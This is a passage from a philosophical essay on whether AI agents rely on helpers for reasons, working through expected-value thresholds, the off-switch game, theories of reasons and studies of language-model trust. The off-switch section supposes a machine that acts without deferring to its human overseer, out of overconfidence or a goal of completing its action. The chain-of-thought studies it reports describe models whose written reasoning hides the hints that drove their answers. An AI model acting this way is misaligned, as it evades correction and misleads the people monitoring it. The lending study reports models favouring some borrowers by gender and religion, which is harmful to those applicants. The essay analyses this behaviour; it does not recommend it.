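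In *A probabilistic theory of trust concerning artificial intelligence* (2022), Saleh Afroogh argues that existing theories can't accommodate all the kinds of trust that involve AI, including an AI agent's trust in another AI agent, a human or an object, and a human's trust in an AI agent. To cover more of these cases, he proposes a theory based on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. An example is the probability that the reviewer will report by six given that it has only two other jobs. One advantage of probabilities is that they apply equally well to people, programs and objects such as bridges.

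A probabilistic theory can explain how an agent forms an expectation about a helper, but it must also include the agent's goal to explain why the agent would rely on one. An agent can estimate a probability without wanting anything that depends on it, just as a weather service can calculate the chance of rain in a town where it has no plans.

*Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022), from Delft University of Technology, studies the case in which the helper is a person. It defines artificial trust as an artificial agent's belief in someone's trustworthiness, and reliance as the behaviour that results. The aim is for robots to learn when to ask a teammate for help and when to offer it, for example during a search for survivors after a disaster. A robot would use what it can observe of people's behaviour to estimate their ability, benevolence and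 integrity, and so whether they can do a task and whether they will.

In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) had 54 people play a ten-minute game in a simulated supermarket to find out which behaviour an AI should observe. Two artificial agents, X and Z, kept asking for products. Players chose which agent to help, then either fetched the product, gave up, or pressed "Collected" without having it. A false claim earned the player the same 10 personal points as a real delivery, but the team lost 5 points instead of gaining 10.

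Centeio Jorge and colleagues used speed as a sign of ability, helping one agent more than the other as a sign of benevolence towards that agent, and lies and abandoned tasks as signs of low integrity. These cues seemed to be related to trustworthiness, but the players' strategies and their views of costs and benefits mattered more. Choosing the cues also required some judgement. A player who gives up may lack persistence or may just be unable to find the product. The researchers treated giving up as a sign of low integrity because they considered the task easy enough for everyone.

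Strategic behavior is a problem for any agent that predicts people from their records. Someone who delivers every product when she is playing for the team may start lying when she is paid by personal score, even though her abilities and character haven't changed. To predict her behavior, an agent would have to know what she stood to gain from each choice as well as what she had done before.

Both Delft papers are about helping a team achieve its goal, and neither explains what would make that goal the artificial agent's own. Other models also take agents' goals as given. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, turn Castelfranchi and Falcone's concepts into a formal logic for checking, for example, whether one agent will eventually trust another to complete a task. They regard having one's own goals and intentions as a key part of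 autonomy. But their model gives each agent a set of possible goals and a rule for how likely it is to change from one to another, and they say they don't discuss where such rules come from.

These researchers wanted to calculate or verify evaluations, so they didn't need to settle what a purpose is. But this means their models can't show that an AI agent meets the purpose condition. If the repair agent has an end on one of the accounts already considered, the models describe how it could evaluate help with that end. Otherwise, they describe a calculation that uses someone else's end.

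### When help is worth relying on

Suppose that help succeeds with probability *p*. It is worth *V* to the agent's end if it succeeds and costs *L* if it fails, and doing the task alone is worth *S*. The expected value of relying is then *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Relying is better than doing the task alone if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*

Adding *L* to both sides and dividing by *V* + *L*, which is positive in any ordinary case, gives

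*p* > (*S* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*)

For the repair agent, a sound review from another agent might be worth 100 because it leaves the afternoon free for testing. A failed review might be worth −50, and doing the review alone might be worth 70. The threshold probability of a sound review is then (70 + 50)/(100 + 50), or 0.8. At that probability, relying on the other agent is worth 80 − 10, or 70, the same as doing the review alone.

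The threshold varies a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | *V* | *L* | *S* | Rely if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair agent as described | 100 | 50 | 70 | 0.80 |
| The agent can't review code itself | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| It would learn of a failure in time to do a hurried review worth 40 | 100 | −40 | 70 | 0.50 |
| A failure would let a thief take a very large sum | 100 | 10,000 | 70 | 0.997 |
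| Alonso's hopeful dancer, who loses little if Maria refuses | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |

This is a more exact version of Alonso's requirement that an agent have good reason to think relying on another would serve its end. A fixed threshold, like one an engineer might use for e-trust, would not suit both the dancer and the repair agent.

The result in the fourth row is sensitive to small errors in probability. If the repair agent puts the chance of success at 0.999, relying is worth about 90 and looks better than doing the review alone. If the true chance is 0.99, relying is worth −1. Few agents have enough evidence to tell these two probabilities apart. Castelfranchi and Falcone propose a separate limit on acceptable damage, which rules out any option whose failure would be bad enough, however unlikely the failure is and however large the possible gain. Such a limit sometimes forbids good bets,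 but an agent that can't estimate small probabilities well may lose less by following it than by trusting its own expected-value calculations.

In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara use the same basic comparison. Their agents work out the expected value of delegating to each available helper, and delegate to the best one only if that is worth more than abstaining. They then use the outcome to update their estimates. But these agents can also influence a helper's chance of success, because it partly depends on how hard the helper chooses to work.

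Suppose a reviewer run by another company succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it works carefully and 60 per cent if it hurries, and that careful work costs it an extra 3 units. Without an incentive it will hurry, and relying on it will be worth only 60 − 20, or 40. A bonus of *B* for a successful review makes careful work worthwhile if 0.9*B* − 3 is more than 0.6*B*, so *B* must be more than 10. The repair agent would then expect to pay about 9, and relying on the reviewer would be worth 90 − 5 − 9, or 76, which is more than the 70 the agent could get alone. The repair agent made the reviewer worth relying on by understanding why it might do badly, which it couldn't have learned from a success rate.

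### Finding out about an unknown helper

If agents rely only on helpers who are already above the threshold, they may never find out about the others. Burnett and colleagues worry that this could paralyse a whole system of agents, because agents won't delegate without evidence that they can get only by delegating. One of their remedies is to put more resources into monitoring early jobs, so that the agent learns more from them.

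Suppose half of all reviewers are dependable and do jobs that turn out well 90 per cent of the time, while the other half do jobs that turn out well only 20 per cent of the time. The repair agent would then estimate a 0.55 chance that a new reviewer's job will turn out well, which is below its threshold of 0.8. It could set a trial job on old code, where it already has the right answer and a failure does no harm. If the trial goes well, the probability that the reviewer is dependable is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, by Bayes' theorem, and the estimate for its next job rises to 0.77. A second success raises that estimate to 0.87.

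If the agent planned to stop after one trial, the result could not change its decision, because even a success would leave the estimate below 0.8 and the agent would still do the review itself. Two trials could change the decision. There is a 42.5 per cent chance that both go well, and relying would then be worth about 80, or 10 more than doing the review alone. The trials are therefore worth running if their expected cost is below about 4.3. Agents like those in Burnett and colleagues' model, which estimate the value of monitoring by imagining one more observation, would miss the benefit of running two trials.

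Castelfranchi and Falcone's general rule is that an agent should stop gathering evidence when getting another piece would take more resources than the improvement in its decision is worth. On this view, an agent can be too cautious even if all its beliefs are accurate. For example, a repair agent that spent the whole afternoon testing reviewers would know exactly whom to rely on but have no time left to use their help.

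### When the agent isn't sure what its end requires

So far, the agent has known what a good result would be worth. In 2016 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described the off-switch game, in which a machine doesn't know this. The machine is considering an action that a human may or may not want. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

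Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −10. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The machine gains by leaving her in control of the switch because her decision reflects information it lacks.

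A human who makes mistakes is less useful. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, a machine inclined to act should defer if the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. For example, a machine that is 95 per cent sure the action is good gains nothing by deferring to someone who is wrong one time in ten.

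The value of deferring also depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. If she is too busy to think and sometimes allows bad actions, but never stops good ones, deferring is worth 6 − 4*e*. Even if she approves everything, this is at least the 2 the machine would get by acting at once. So the repair agent has no reason to stop asking a manager who approves proposals without reading them, unless waiting for her answer makes the outcome worse.

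The machine's overconfidence is a greater danger. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good when the evidence supports only 60 per cent, and the human is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The machine will calculate that she is more likely to be wrong than it is, so it will act without deferring to her. Given the evidence, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5. The machine undervalues her help because it misjudges how much it needs it.

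The game assumes that the machine's purpose is to get the human what she wants. Its payoff is defined as hers, and it is unsure only about what would increase it. The game doesn't explain how a machine could acquire this purpose, or how anyone could tell that it had. If the machine instead valued completing the action at 10 whether or not the human wanted it, acting at once would be worth 10. Deferring to a human who never errs would be worth only 6, because she would stop it four times in ten. An agent that only wants its test to pass and an agent that wants a working program might make the same estimate of the manager's judgement, but the first might conclude that it should avoid asking her.

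### Whose evaluation it is

Agents X and Z did not evaluate the shoppers in the supermarket game. Centeio Jorge and colleagues report that the two agents had no autonomy and didn't learn, and the researchers themselves calculated the measures of ability and integrity from the recorded moves. A sceptic can say that people also do the evaluating in the other models, only less visibly. Someone chose the formula, set the penalty for a failed review at 50, and wrote the program that compares the result with 0.8. On this view, when the program picks a reviewer, it applies an evaluation that its designers made in advance.

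This is convincing about a program with a fixed list of approved reviewers, but less so about one that learns. The designers of the trial-job method don't know whether a particular reviewer is good, and may never have heard of it. If two companies install the same program, one copy may come to rely on a reviewer that the other rejects, because the reviewer handles the first company's code well and the second's badly. To find out which reviewer each copy favours, the designers would have to look at what that copy has learned.

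The sceptic may answer that the designers still wrote the rule for learning, but designing a method of evaluation is different from making an evaluation with it. A nurse can use a chart that somebody else devised to decide which patients are likely to fall. If she records that a man is at high risk, that evaluation isn't made by the people who devised the chart, who never met him. The comparison shows that supplying a program's method isn't enough to make every result the designers' own. It doesn't show that the program understands what it is doing as the nurse does, and one can still ask whether the result of its calculation is ever a reason for the program itself.

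Learning alone can't be enough, since a router that tracks delays also revises its estimates. An agent needs to connect what it learns about the helper with the purpose of the help. Suppose the manager says that the repair will run only on a practice copy of the payments program, where no real money can be lost. A program that updates its estimate of the reviewer's chance of success, but always compares it with a threshold of 0.8 set by its designers, would keep rejecting a reviewer that was now good enough. An agent that lowered its threshold on hearing the news, and sent the code to that reviewer, would have judged for itself how likely success needed to be.

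## Whether an AI agent can act for a pragmatic reason

A repair agent that accepts a weaker reviewer when no real money is at stake does what there is good reason to do, but it might do so by luck or from a habit of using that reviewer. To tell whether it acted for that reason, we have to separate several things that people call reasons.

Suppose an AI agent has code to send for review, and one reviewer's queue is empty. The empty queue is a reason to choose that reviewer, even if the agent hasn't checked. Once the agent reads the reviewer's status page, it has that reason, meaning that it can now use it. But the agent acts on the reason only if the empty queue leads it to choose this reviewer. If it always picks the first name on the list, it isn't acting on that reason.

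In *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, Alvarez (2018) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, in the light of which someone acts, and explanatory reasons, which explain why someone acts. One fact can play all three roles. The fact that there is an important lecture on Saturday favours Ada's going into college, motivates her to go and explains why she went. Her knowledge of the lecture also explains why she went, but it isn't what motivated her. Similarly, a reviewer's place on the list might explain why the repair agent chose that reviewer, even if the agent didn't see it as counting in the reviewer's favour.

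Alvarez holds that all these reasons are facts, while her opponents hold that at least some are mental states, such as beliefs. But she accepts that nobody can act for a reason without being aware of it in some way. So the repair agent can act on the empty queue, on either view, only if it has registered that the queue is empty.

### Useful to rely on, but not trustworthy

An agent can have reasons to rely on another party that have nothing to do with how good that party is. Suppose the manager asks the repair agent to try a new reviewer on a small change, to find out whether the reviewer is worth its fee. Her request gives the agent a good reason to send the reviewer some code without being a reason to believe that the reviewer's report will be right.

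In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) argues that pragmatic reasons cannot support trust. In a drama class exercise, someone closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch her. If she believes that they will catch her, she fully trusts them. But she may doubt it and fall anyway because the exercise is good for the group. Hieronymi calls this entrusting, and thinks that the more someone needs such reasons to overcome her doubts, the less she trusts.

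Her argument is clearest when trusting someone just means believing them. An accused friend says she is innocent and wants you to believe her. You can act as if she is innocent for the sake of the friendship, but the friendship's value can't be your reason for believing her, because it has no bearing on whether she did it. Similarly, a tight deadline may justify the repair agent in planning on the reviewer's report, but it isn't evidence that the code is safe.

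According to Hieronymi, relying on someone does not amount to trust, even when good evidence supports it. If you believe your friend only because her statements usually turn out to be true, you are treating her like a good thermometer. Much of what engineers call artificial trust is this kind of reliance on other agents.

Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, distinguishes two kinds of trust. In predictive trust, one depends on someone and expects them to do something, and a desire for the result can explain why one depends on them. In affective trust, one also expects them to treat that dependence as a reason to do it. Montaigne let a servant keep his purse unsupervised, and thought this obliged the man to be honest. Faulkner argues that this could work only if the servant saw it as a sign of Montaigne's good opinion, not as a trick to make him behave. So serving an end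 isn't enough for affective trust, even if the end is to make someone trustworthy.

Faulkner and Hieronymi disagree about whether trust requires belief. Faulkner thinks a man can trust his estranged wife to meet him without any confidence that she will come, and Hieronymi would presumably call this entrusting. But neither gives a reason to deny that usefulness can be a reason for relying. If the repair agent chooses a reviewer only because it is useful, that may fall short of trust, but it is still a good way to rely on the reviewer.

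### Which ends supply reasons

Whether a reviewer's usefulness is a reason to use it may depend on the end it is useful for. On one view, any end an agent has gives it some reason to take the means, so a man who decides to poison his neighbour acquires a new reason to buy poison just by deciding. Philosophers who find this absurd often say that only ends worth having give reasons. The poisoner is still inconsistent if he keeps his plan and won't buy poison, but he should fix that by dropping the plan.

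If any end can give an agent a pragmatic reason, the repair agent has a reason to use a skilled reviewer as soon as it adopts its assigned purpose. If the end must be worth having, the agent still has that reason, because the company needs the money and accurate accounts. Stopping double payments is no less worthwhile if the manager thought of it first. But if a thief told the same agent to redirect the payments to him, then on this stricter view another agent's skill at hiding transfers would be no reason to rely on that agent.

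The thief's agent might still choose its accomplice because of that skill, just as the poisoner might choose a poison because it has no taste. The dispute is about what favours an action, and an agent can be moved by something that doesn't really favour what it does. Alonso's second condition also allows this, because it requires good reasons to believe that relying is a means to the end, and the thief's agent could have plenty of those.

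### Fit, guidance and judgement

Suppose the repair agent picks a slow reviewer that is good at finding security flaws. Its choice could be connected with that reason to three different degrees:

1. **Fit:** the agent does what the reason recommends.
2. **Guidance:** the agent represents the fact that this reviewer would help to make the program secure, and this representation leads to the choice.
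3. **Judgement:** the agent also takes that fact to count in favour of the choice, and can question this and change its mind.

The behavior of a sorting machine in a parcel depot can fit a reason, but the machine doesn't act for that reason. Suppose it weighs each parcel and pushes anything over 30 kilograms to a second machine with a stronger belt. There is a good reason to do this, because heavy parcels would tear the first machine's belt. The engineers had that reason when they designed the machine, but the machine responds only to weight. It would keep sending heavy parcels to the second machine even if someone fitted that machine with a weak belt.

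Psychologists have a way to tell guidance from habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. In a later test in which the lever delivered no pellets, these rats pressed it less than the others, even though pressing had never led to anything bad. The natural explanation is that they represented pressing as a way to get pellets and no longer wanted pellets. Adams also found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after pellets had been paired with illness, as if from habit.

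Some animals seem to be guided by a reason when they seek help. In 2006 Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello reported an experiment in which a chimpanzee could reach a tray of food only by pulling both ends of a rope at once. It could also open a door to let in a partner. The chimpanzees opened the door more often when the ends were too far apart for one animal to pull alone. Given a choice of two partners, they came to prefer the one that was better at the task. They may have simply learned which partner tended to be followed by food, so the experiment doesn't prove that they understood what made that partner better.

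Would this be acting for a reason? Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, says that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for action that they can't use in other contexts. She thinks a reason is the animal's own only if the animal can make mistakes and its behavior is holistic, which means roughly that what it does depends on how several of its states work together. She doesn't require it to be able to use what it knows in every kind of inference. Sarah Boysen's work with chimpanzees suggests how narrow an island could be. Her chimpanzees had to point to the smaller of two amounts of sweets to get the larger. They kept pointing to the larger amount when they could see the sweets, but did much better when numerals stood for the amounts.

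In *Agency, intelligence and reasons in animals*, Glock (2019) also argues that higher animals can act for reasons, and rejects the traditional view that creatures without language merely behave. In *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, Keil notes that Glock's case relies on an objectivist theory of reasons. If reasons are facts, as Alvarez also thinks, then a chimpanzee's reason for opening the door can be that the rope needs two pullers. The chimpanzee has to be sensitive to that fact, but it needn't think about reasons.

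We could test the repair agent much as the rats were tested. Just before it sends its code to the slow reviewer, we tell it that this reviewer has stopped checking for security flaws. An agent acting from habit would send the code anyway, while one guided by what the review is for would look elsewhere without first having to get a useless report. Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether a language model has a mind. Guidance requires both, and the representation must also produce the action. This causal link is harder to establish, as it was with the maps that probes decoded from a model's activity.

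If Hurley is right, the agent could pass the test when choosing about code, fail it when choosing about hiring a caterer, and still have its own reasons for the choice about code.

### The argument that judgement is necessary

A sceptic can accept all this and say that guidance is still too little. Boghossian (2014), in *What is inference?*, proposes a condition on inference that philosophers call the taking condition. A thinker who infers something must take her premises to support her conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. Boghossian sets practical reasoning aside, but the sceptic can extend the condition to action:

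1. An agent acts for a reason only if it takes some consideration to favour the action, and acts because of that.
2. AI agents don't take anything to favour anything.
3. So AI agents don't act for reasons.

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, defends the taking condition by pointing out that we criticise people for hasty or biased inferences, but not in the same way for misreading someone's face. On his view, inferring is something people do, and it reflects their own view of the evidence. He also describes Tom, who believes that certain spots on the face are a demon's mark and mean that the person will soon die. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots really are a sign of advanced disease, but Tom's belief isn't justified, because he has no good grounds for taking them as evidence of death. The example shows that a bad view of the evidence can spoil an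 inference, but not that every inference needs such a view.

The sceptic can support the second premise with Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which argues that a language model's operation consists entirely of learned mappings from inputs to probable outputs, that picking among those outputs at random isn't choice, and that reasons don't guide the outputs. Keshet is right that random picking isn't choice. But a complete mathematical description of the model doesn't rule out a true description in terms of reasons, just as a complete chemical description of Ada's brain wouldn't show that the lecture had nothing to do with her trip. Keshet is also mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which may well require more than reliance does.

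In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. Associations don't respond to reasons. For example, someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that the dish had been poisoned. Associations weaken instead when someone repeatedly meets one thing without the other, or when one is paired with something of the opposite value. Gottlieb and colleagues think that further training on text works in the first way, and training on human ratings in the second.

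They find messages in a conversation harder to classify. Telling a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas seems to give it a reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. But they argue that a subject must believe something for it to be the subject's motivating reason. A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Those don't change during a conversation, so the message can't become a belief or the model's reason.

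By this argument, the reviewer's crash can't be the repair agent's reason for finding another reviewer, even if the agent would have stayed with the first one had it not crashed. The weak step is the claim that beliefs have to be in the weights. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a message might produce a passing judgement without changing any weights. They also hope it doesn't matter whether they mean a model or one of its running instances. It matters a lot for the repair agent, because the model has the same weights at three o'clock as at two, but this thread now has an error message in its text, which can affect everything it does for the rest of the afternoon.

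*Language and Thought* (2025) comes close to the opposite view, arguing that language models regularly make reasonably good inferences across most of the subjects people reason about. It adds that once we see they aren't just parroting, we need little more argument to show that they infer. Gottlieb and colleagues fairly reply to arguments like this that seeing also involves inference, but the visual system does the inferring, not the person. Their reply is less convincing when an agent writes down its steps and uses them to plan its work.

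### A regress, and the trouble with children

The demand for judgement at every step has a serious problem of its own. In 1895 Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, had the Tortoise accept two premises of a proof:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.

The Tortoise won't yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still won't accept Z, so Achilles has to add (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. This repeats, and months later Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, with millions to go.

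The same can happen with action. The repair agent wants a secure program and represents a thorough review as a way to get one. Suppose these two states can't lead it to ask for the review unless it also judges that they favour doing so. Then it is unclear why adding that judgement should be enough, without another judgement that all three favour asking. McHugh and Way (2016) conclude in *Against the Taking Condition* that taking can't be an extra premise, and that it is hard to explain what else it does. They also ask what would make it rational to take, say, fingerprints on a weapon as a sign that the butler did it. Rationally taking them that way would normally require an inference, which would require another taking.

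Defenders have some replies. Valaris reports that Boghossian treats following a rule of inference as a basic capacity that we can't analyse further. This stops the regress, but makes it hard to say why a machine couldn't have the capacity. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that a system has an implicit form of taking if a rule built into it guides its move from one thought to another. Whether a language model works like that would then be an open question, though Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that such models lack representations with the right kind of structure. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, rejects the condition, arguing that takings can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we think we get by inference. However, he also thinks that desire requires feeling.

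A weaker requirement avoids the regress. The agent might only need to be able to ask whether a consideration favours the action, without asking every time. A commuter who takes an umbrella because it is raining doesn't usually stop to judge that rain is a reason to take one, but she could defend the choice if someone questioned it. Even McHugh and Way agree that something goes badly wrong if a person concludes from her horoscope that she will pass a test while thinking that horoscopes don't predict test results. If the repair agent accepted that a review would do nothing for security, but still cited security as its reason for getting one, we should doubt that security was its reason.

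But the modest demand still seems to exclude small children and most animals. Boghossian's examples raise doubts about the stronger demand. In one, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. Boghossian grants elsewhere that there seems to be no state of taking in a quick inference like this. He also discusses inference in children, using the example of a boy, Jack, who sees Jill's bicycle during hide and seek.

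A two-year-old who can't reach the biscuits might fetch her father rather than her brother because her father can reach the shelf. She can't yet consider whether his height counts in favour of fetching him, but it is hard to deny that she is acting for a reason. So it seems to be enough that a consideration guides what an agent does, even if the agent can't judge whether it counts in favour of the action. Such judgement adds something important, and it may be necessary before we can hold an agent responsible for its choices, but the sceptic hasn't shown that an agent needs it to rely on someone for a reason.

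### Saying why and choosing why

It also isn't obvious that AI agents lack judgement, because unlike the two-year-old, they can discuss their reasons. The repair agent might write that the slow reviewer finds more flaws, notice that the deadline is close, and decide that a partial review would be better. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and argues that current language models are closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe. But a model could be good at recognising reasons and still not act on them.

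*Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* proposes a test that doesn't depend on what a system says. A system has normative commitments if it can keep performing optimally within its constraints as they change. Suppose the manager moves the deadline to five and forbids outside services. An agent that replans well has shown flexible guidance. But it could adapt to every new rule without considering whether the rule made sense, so the test seems to require less than judgement.

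What an agent writes about its reasons is therefore important evidence, if it can be believed. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the team checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. The team also trained models in six settings where following an incorrect hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

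Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025 without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models tended to answer yes to both or no to both, giving plausible arguments each time. This pattern appeared in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The two studies' figures aren't comparable, because a model's explanation can leave out an influence even when its answers are consistent.

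That year, another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found one pathway inside the model that estimated the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to do the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that such text can be a rationalisation of an answer or part of the computation that produces it. When they made tasks hard enough that models had to write out the steps, the models found it much harder to hide what they were doing. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that longer written reasoning generally made it easier for a monitor to detect properties of a model's behaviour. So the repair agent's written schedule for the afternoon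 probably helps determine what it does, while its one-line explanation for choosing between two reviewers may only be a rationalisation. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

People are often wrong about themselves too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers talked about quality, and none mentioned position. In Alvarez's terms, the position helped to explain their choices but wasn't their motivating reason. People don't conclude from such mistakes that shoppers never buy anything for a reason.

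These studies are mainly evidence about judgement. If a model's stated reason differs from the consideration that led to its choice, the statement is poor evidence of what the model takes to count in favour of a choice. The studies are much weaker evidence against guidance, because a model that follows a hint without mentioning it may well be guided by the information in it. To test for guidance, an investigator has to change the facts or the written reasoning and see whether the choice changes. For example, she could swap the two reviewers' records before the agent reads them. If the agent still picks the same reviewer, and still writes that this one finds more flaws, then finding more flaws was probably not its reason.

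## How current AI agents decide whom to rely on

An investigator can swap two reviewers' records to change only an agent's evidence about its helpers. The investigator can also change the agent's goal, or how much good the help would do. If the agent relies on others for pragmatic reasons, its choices should respond to all three changes.

### Three tests

Suppose the repair agent has been sending its code to the slow, thorough reviewer.

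1. **Change the end.** The manager says that all she needs now is an approval on file by noon. The agent should switch to the quick reviewer.
2. **Change how useful the helper is.** The reviewer is as thorough as ever, but its report would now arrive after the release. The agent should stop sending it code.
3. **Change the evidence about the helper.** The agent reads that the reviewer missed two serious flaws last week. It should look elsewhere or check the report, even if what it read is false.

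An agent that hands tasks over out of habit would keep doing so despite all three changes. The agent's choice should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the list. Passing one test proves little, since a simple program that drops any helper after two failures would pass the third test.

An agent could pass all three tests without acting for a purpose. It might be imitating text in which sensible people make sensible choices. An investigator can check this by inventing rules and costs that make the usual human choice wrong. The prompt might also have told the agent what to choose, in which case removing that instruction should change the choice. An instruction that only gives the agent a goal is not a problem, because the clerk is given her goals too. Finally, the agent might be acting from a habit left by training, which the test that Adams and Dickinson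 used on rats could reveal.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests something similar for people who oversee AI agents. He wants agents to record, for every important choice, the condition under which they would have chosen differently. A second reader then uses the record to predict what the agent will do when circumstances change. For example, if a repair agent writes "quick reviewer if only the approval matters", its manager can check whether it behaves that way. Lumbroso gives illustrations but no controlled evidence, though such records would make the three tests easier to run.

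### Sending money to a partner

Early experiments on whether language models trust anyone mostly used the trust game, which Berg and colleagues introduced in 1995. A sender receives 10 dollars and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner returns as much of it as he likes. If the sender sends *s* dollars and the partner returns a share *r* of the tripled amount, the sender finishes with

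10 − *s* + 3*rs*

Each dollar sent brings back 3*r* dollars, so sending is worthwhile only if the sender expects *r* to be above one third. A sender who cares only about her average payoff should send everything or nothing. Sending half must have another cause, such as caution, generosity or copying what people do.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported that language models send money in trust games, and that GPT-4's behaviour was especially close to people's. They prompted the models to play 53 characters, each with details such as a name, gender and address, so imitation explains this result very well.

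*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) also tested three chatbots without characters. In a single round, the shares they sent did not differ from those people sent. When the game had several rounds, only Claude began as people did, by sending over 60 per cent. ChatGPT-4 and Bard sent around 50 per cent, close to what they had sent in the single round. Repetition gives the partner a reason to return more, so sending becomes more useful. On the second test, a purposeful sender should therefore usually have sent more than in the single round. These models are old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

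Later experiments have better controls. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) pairs the trust game with a version in which the partner can't return anything. A model that sends 5 dollars in both versions is being generous, or copying generous people, and isn't relying on the partner for a return. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) varies how much the partner says it can give back, up to two times the money in one version and up to five times in another. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) varies the model's goal by telling it that it is, for example, a "helpful" or a "profit-maximizing" assistant. Such a label may also suggest how much to send, since profit-maximisers in economics textbooks often send nothing. To separate the goal from the suggestion, one could tell a profit-maximising model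 that this partner always returns half. A model pursuing profit should then send all 10 dollars, which a model copying the textbook character wouldn't do.

### Judging people and weighing advice

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied more ordinary decisions. They described a person whose competence, benevolence and integrity were each high or low, and varied the person's age, gender and religion. Five models from OpenAI and Google decided how much to lend this person, how much to donate, how many days to travel with them as a guide, how many hours to leave children with them, or how to rate them as a manager. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations with the models and asked 1,000 people the same kinds of question.

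Higher competence and integrity generally led to better treatment from both models and people, but the models reacted more strongly. In the manager scenario, high competence raised the models' rating by 3.58 points on average and people's by 1.57.

The weight of each trait also depended on the decision. For GPT-5, the correlation between benevolence and the outcome was 0.13 for the loan and 0.51 for babysitting. The other four models showed a difference in the same direction, and so did people. Having a purpose would explain this difference, because kindness matters more in a babysitter than in a borrower. This is a loose version of the first test, since the scenarios differed in much more than the goal.

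Imitation explains it about as well. The manager scenario is common in research on trust, and Lerman and Dover worried that the models might be repeating what they had read. They added the other four scenarios partly for this reason, but people have also written a lot about babysitters and loans. Other results fit imitation better. Most of the models recommended lending men about 5,000 dollars more than women, and the models added between about 2,000 and 14,000 dollars when the applicant was Jewish. The experimenters assigned these labels independently of the traits, so a lender could learn nothing from them about the borrower that would justify the difference.

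A useful control would make a normally important trait irrelevant. For example, if a government fully guaranteed a loan, the bank would get its money back even if the borrower failed to repay. A model that bases its lending only on expected repayment should then lend the same amount however competent the borrower is, while one that has learned to associate competence with generous loans would still lend less to incompetent borrowers.

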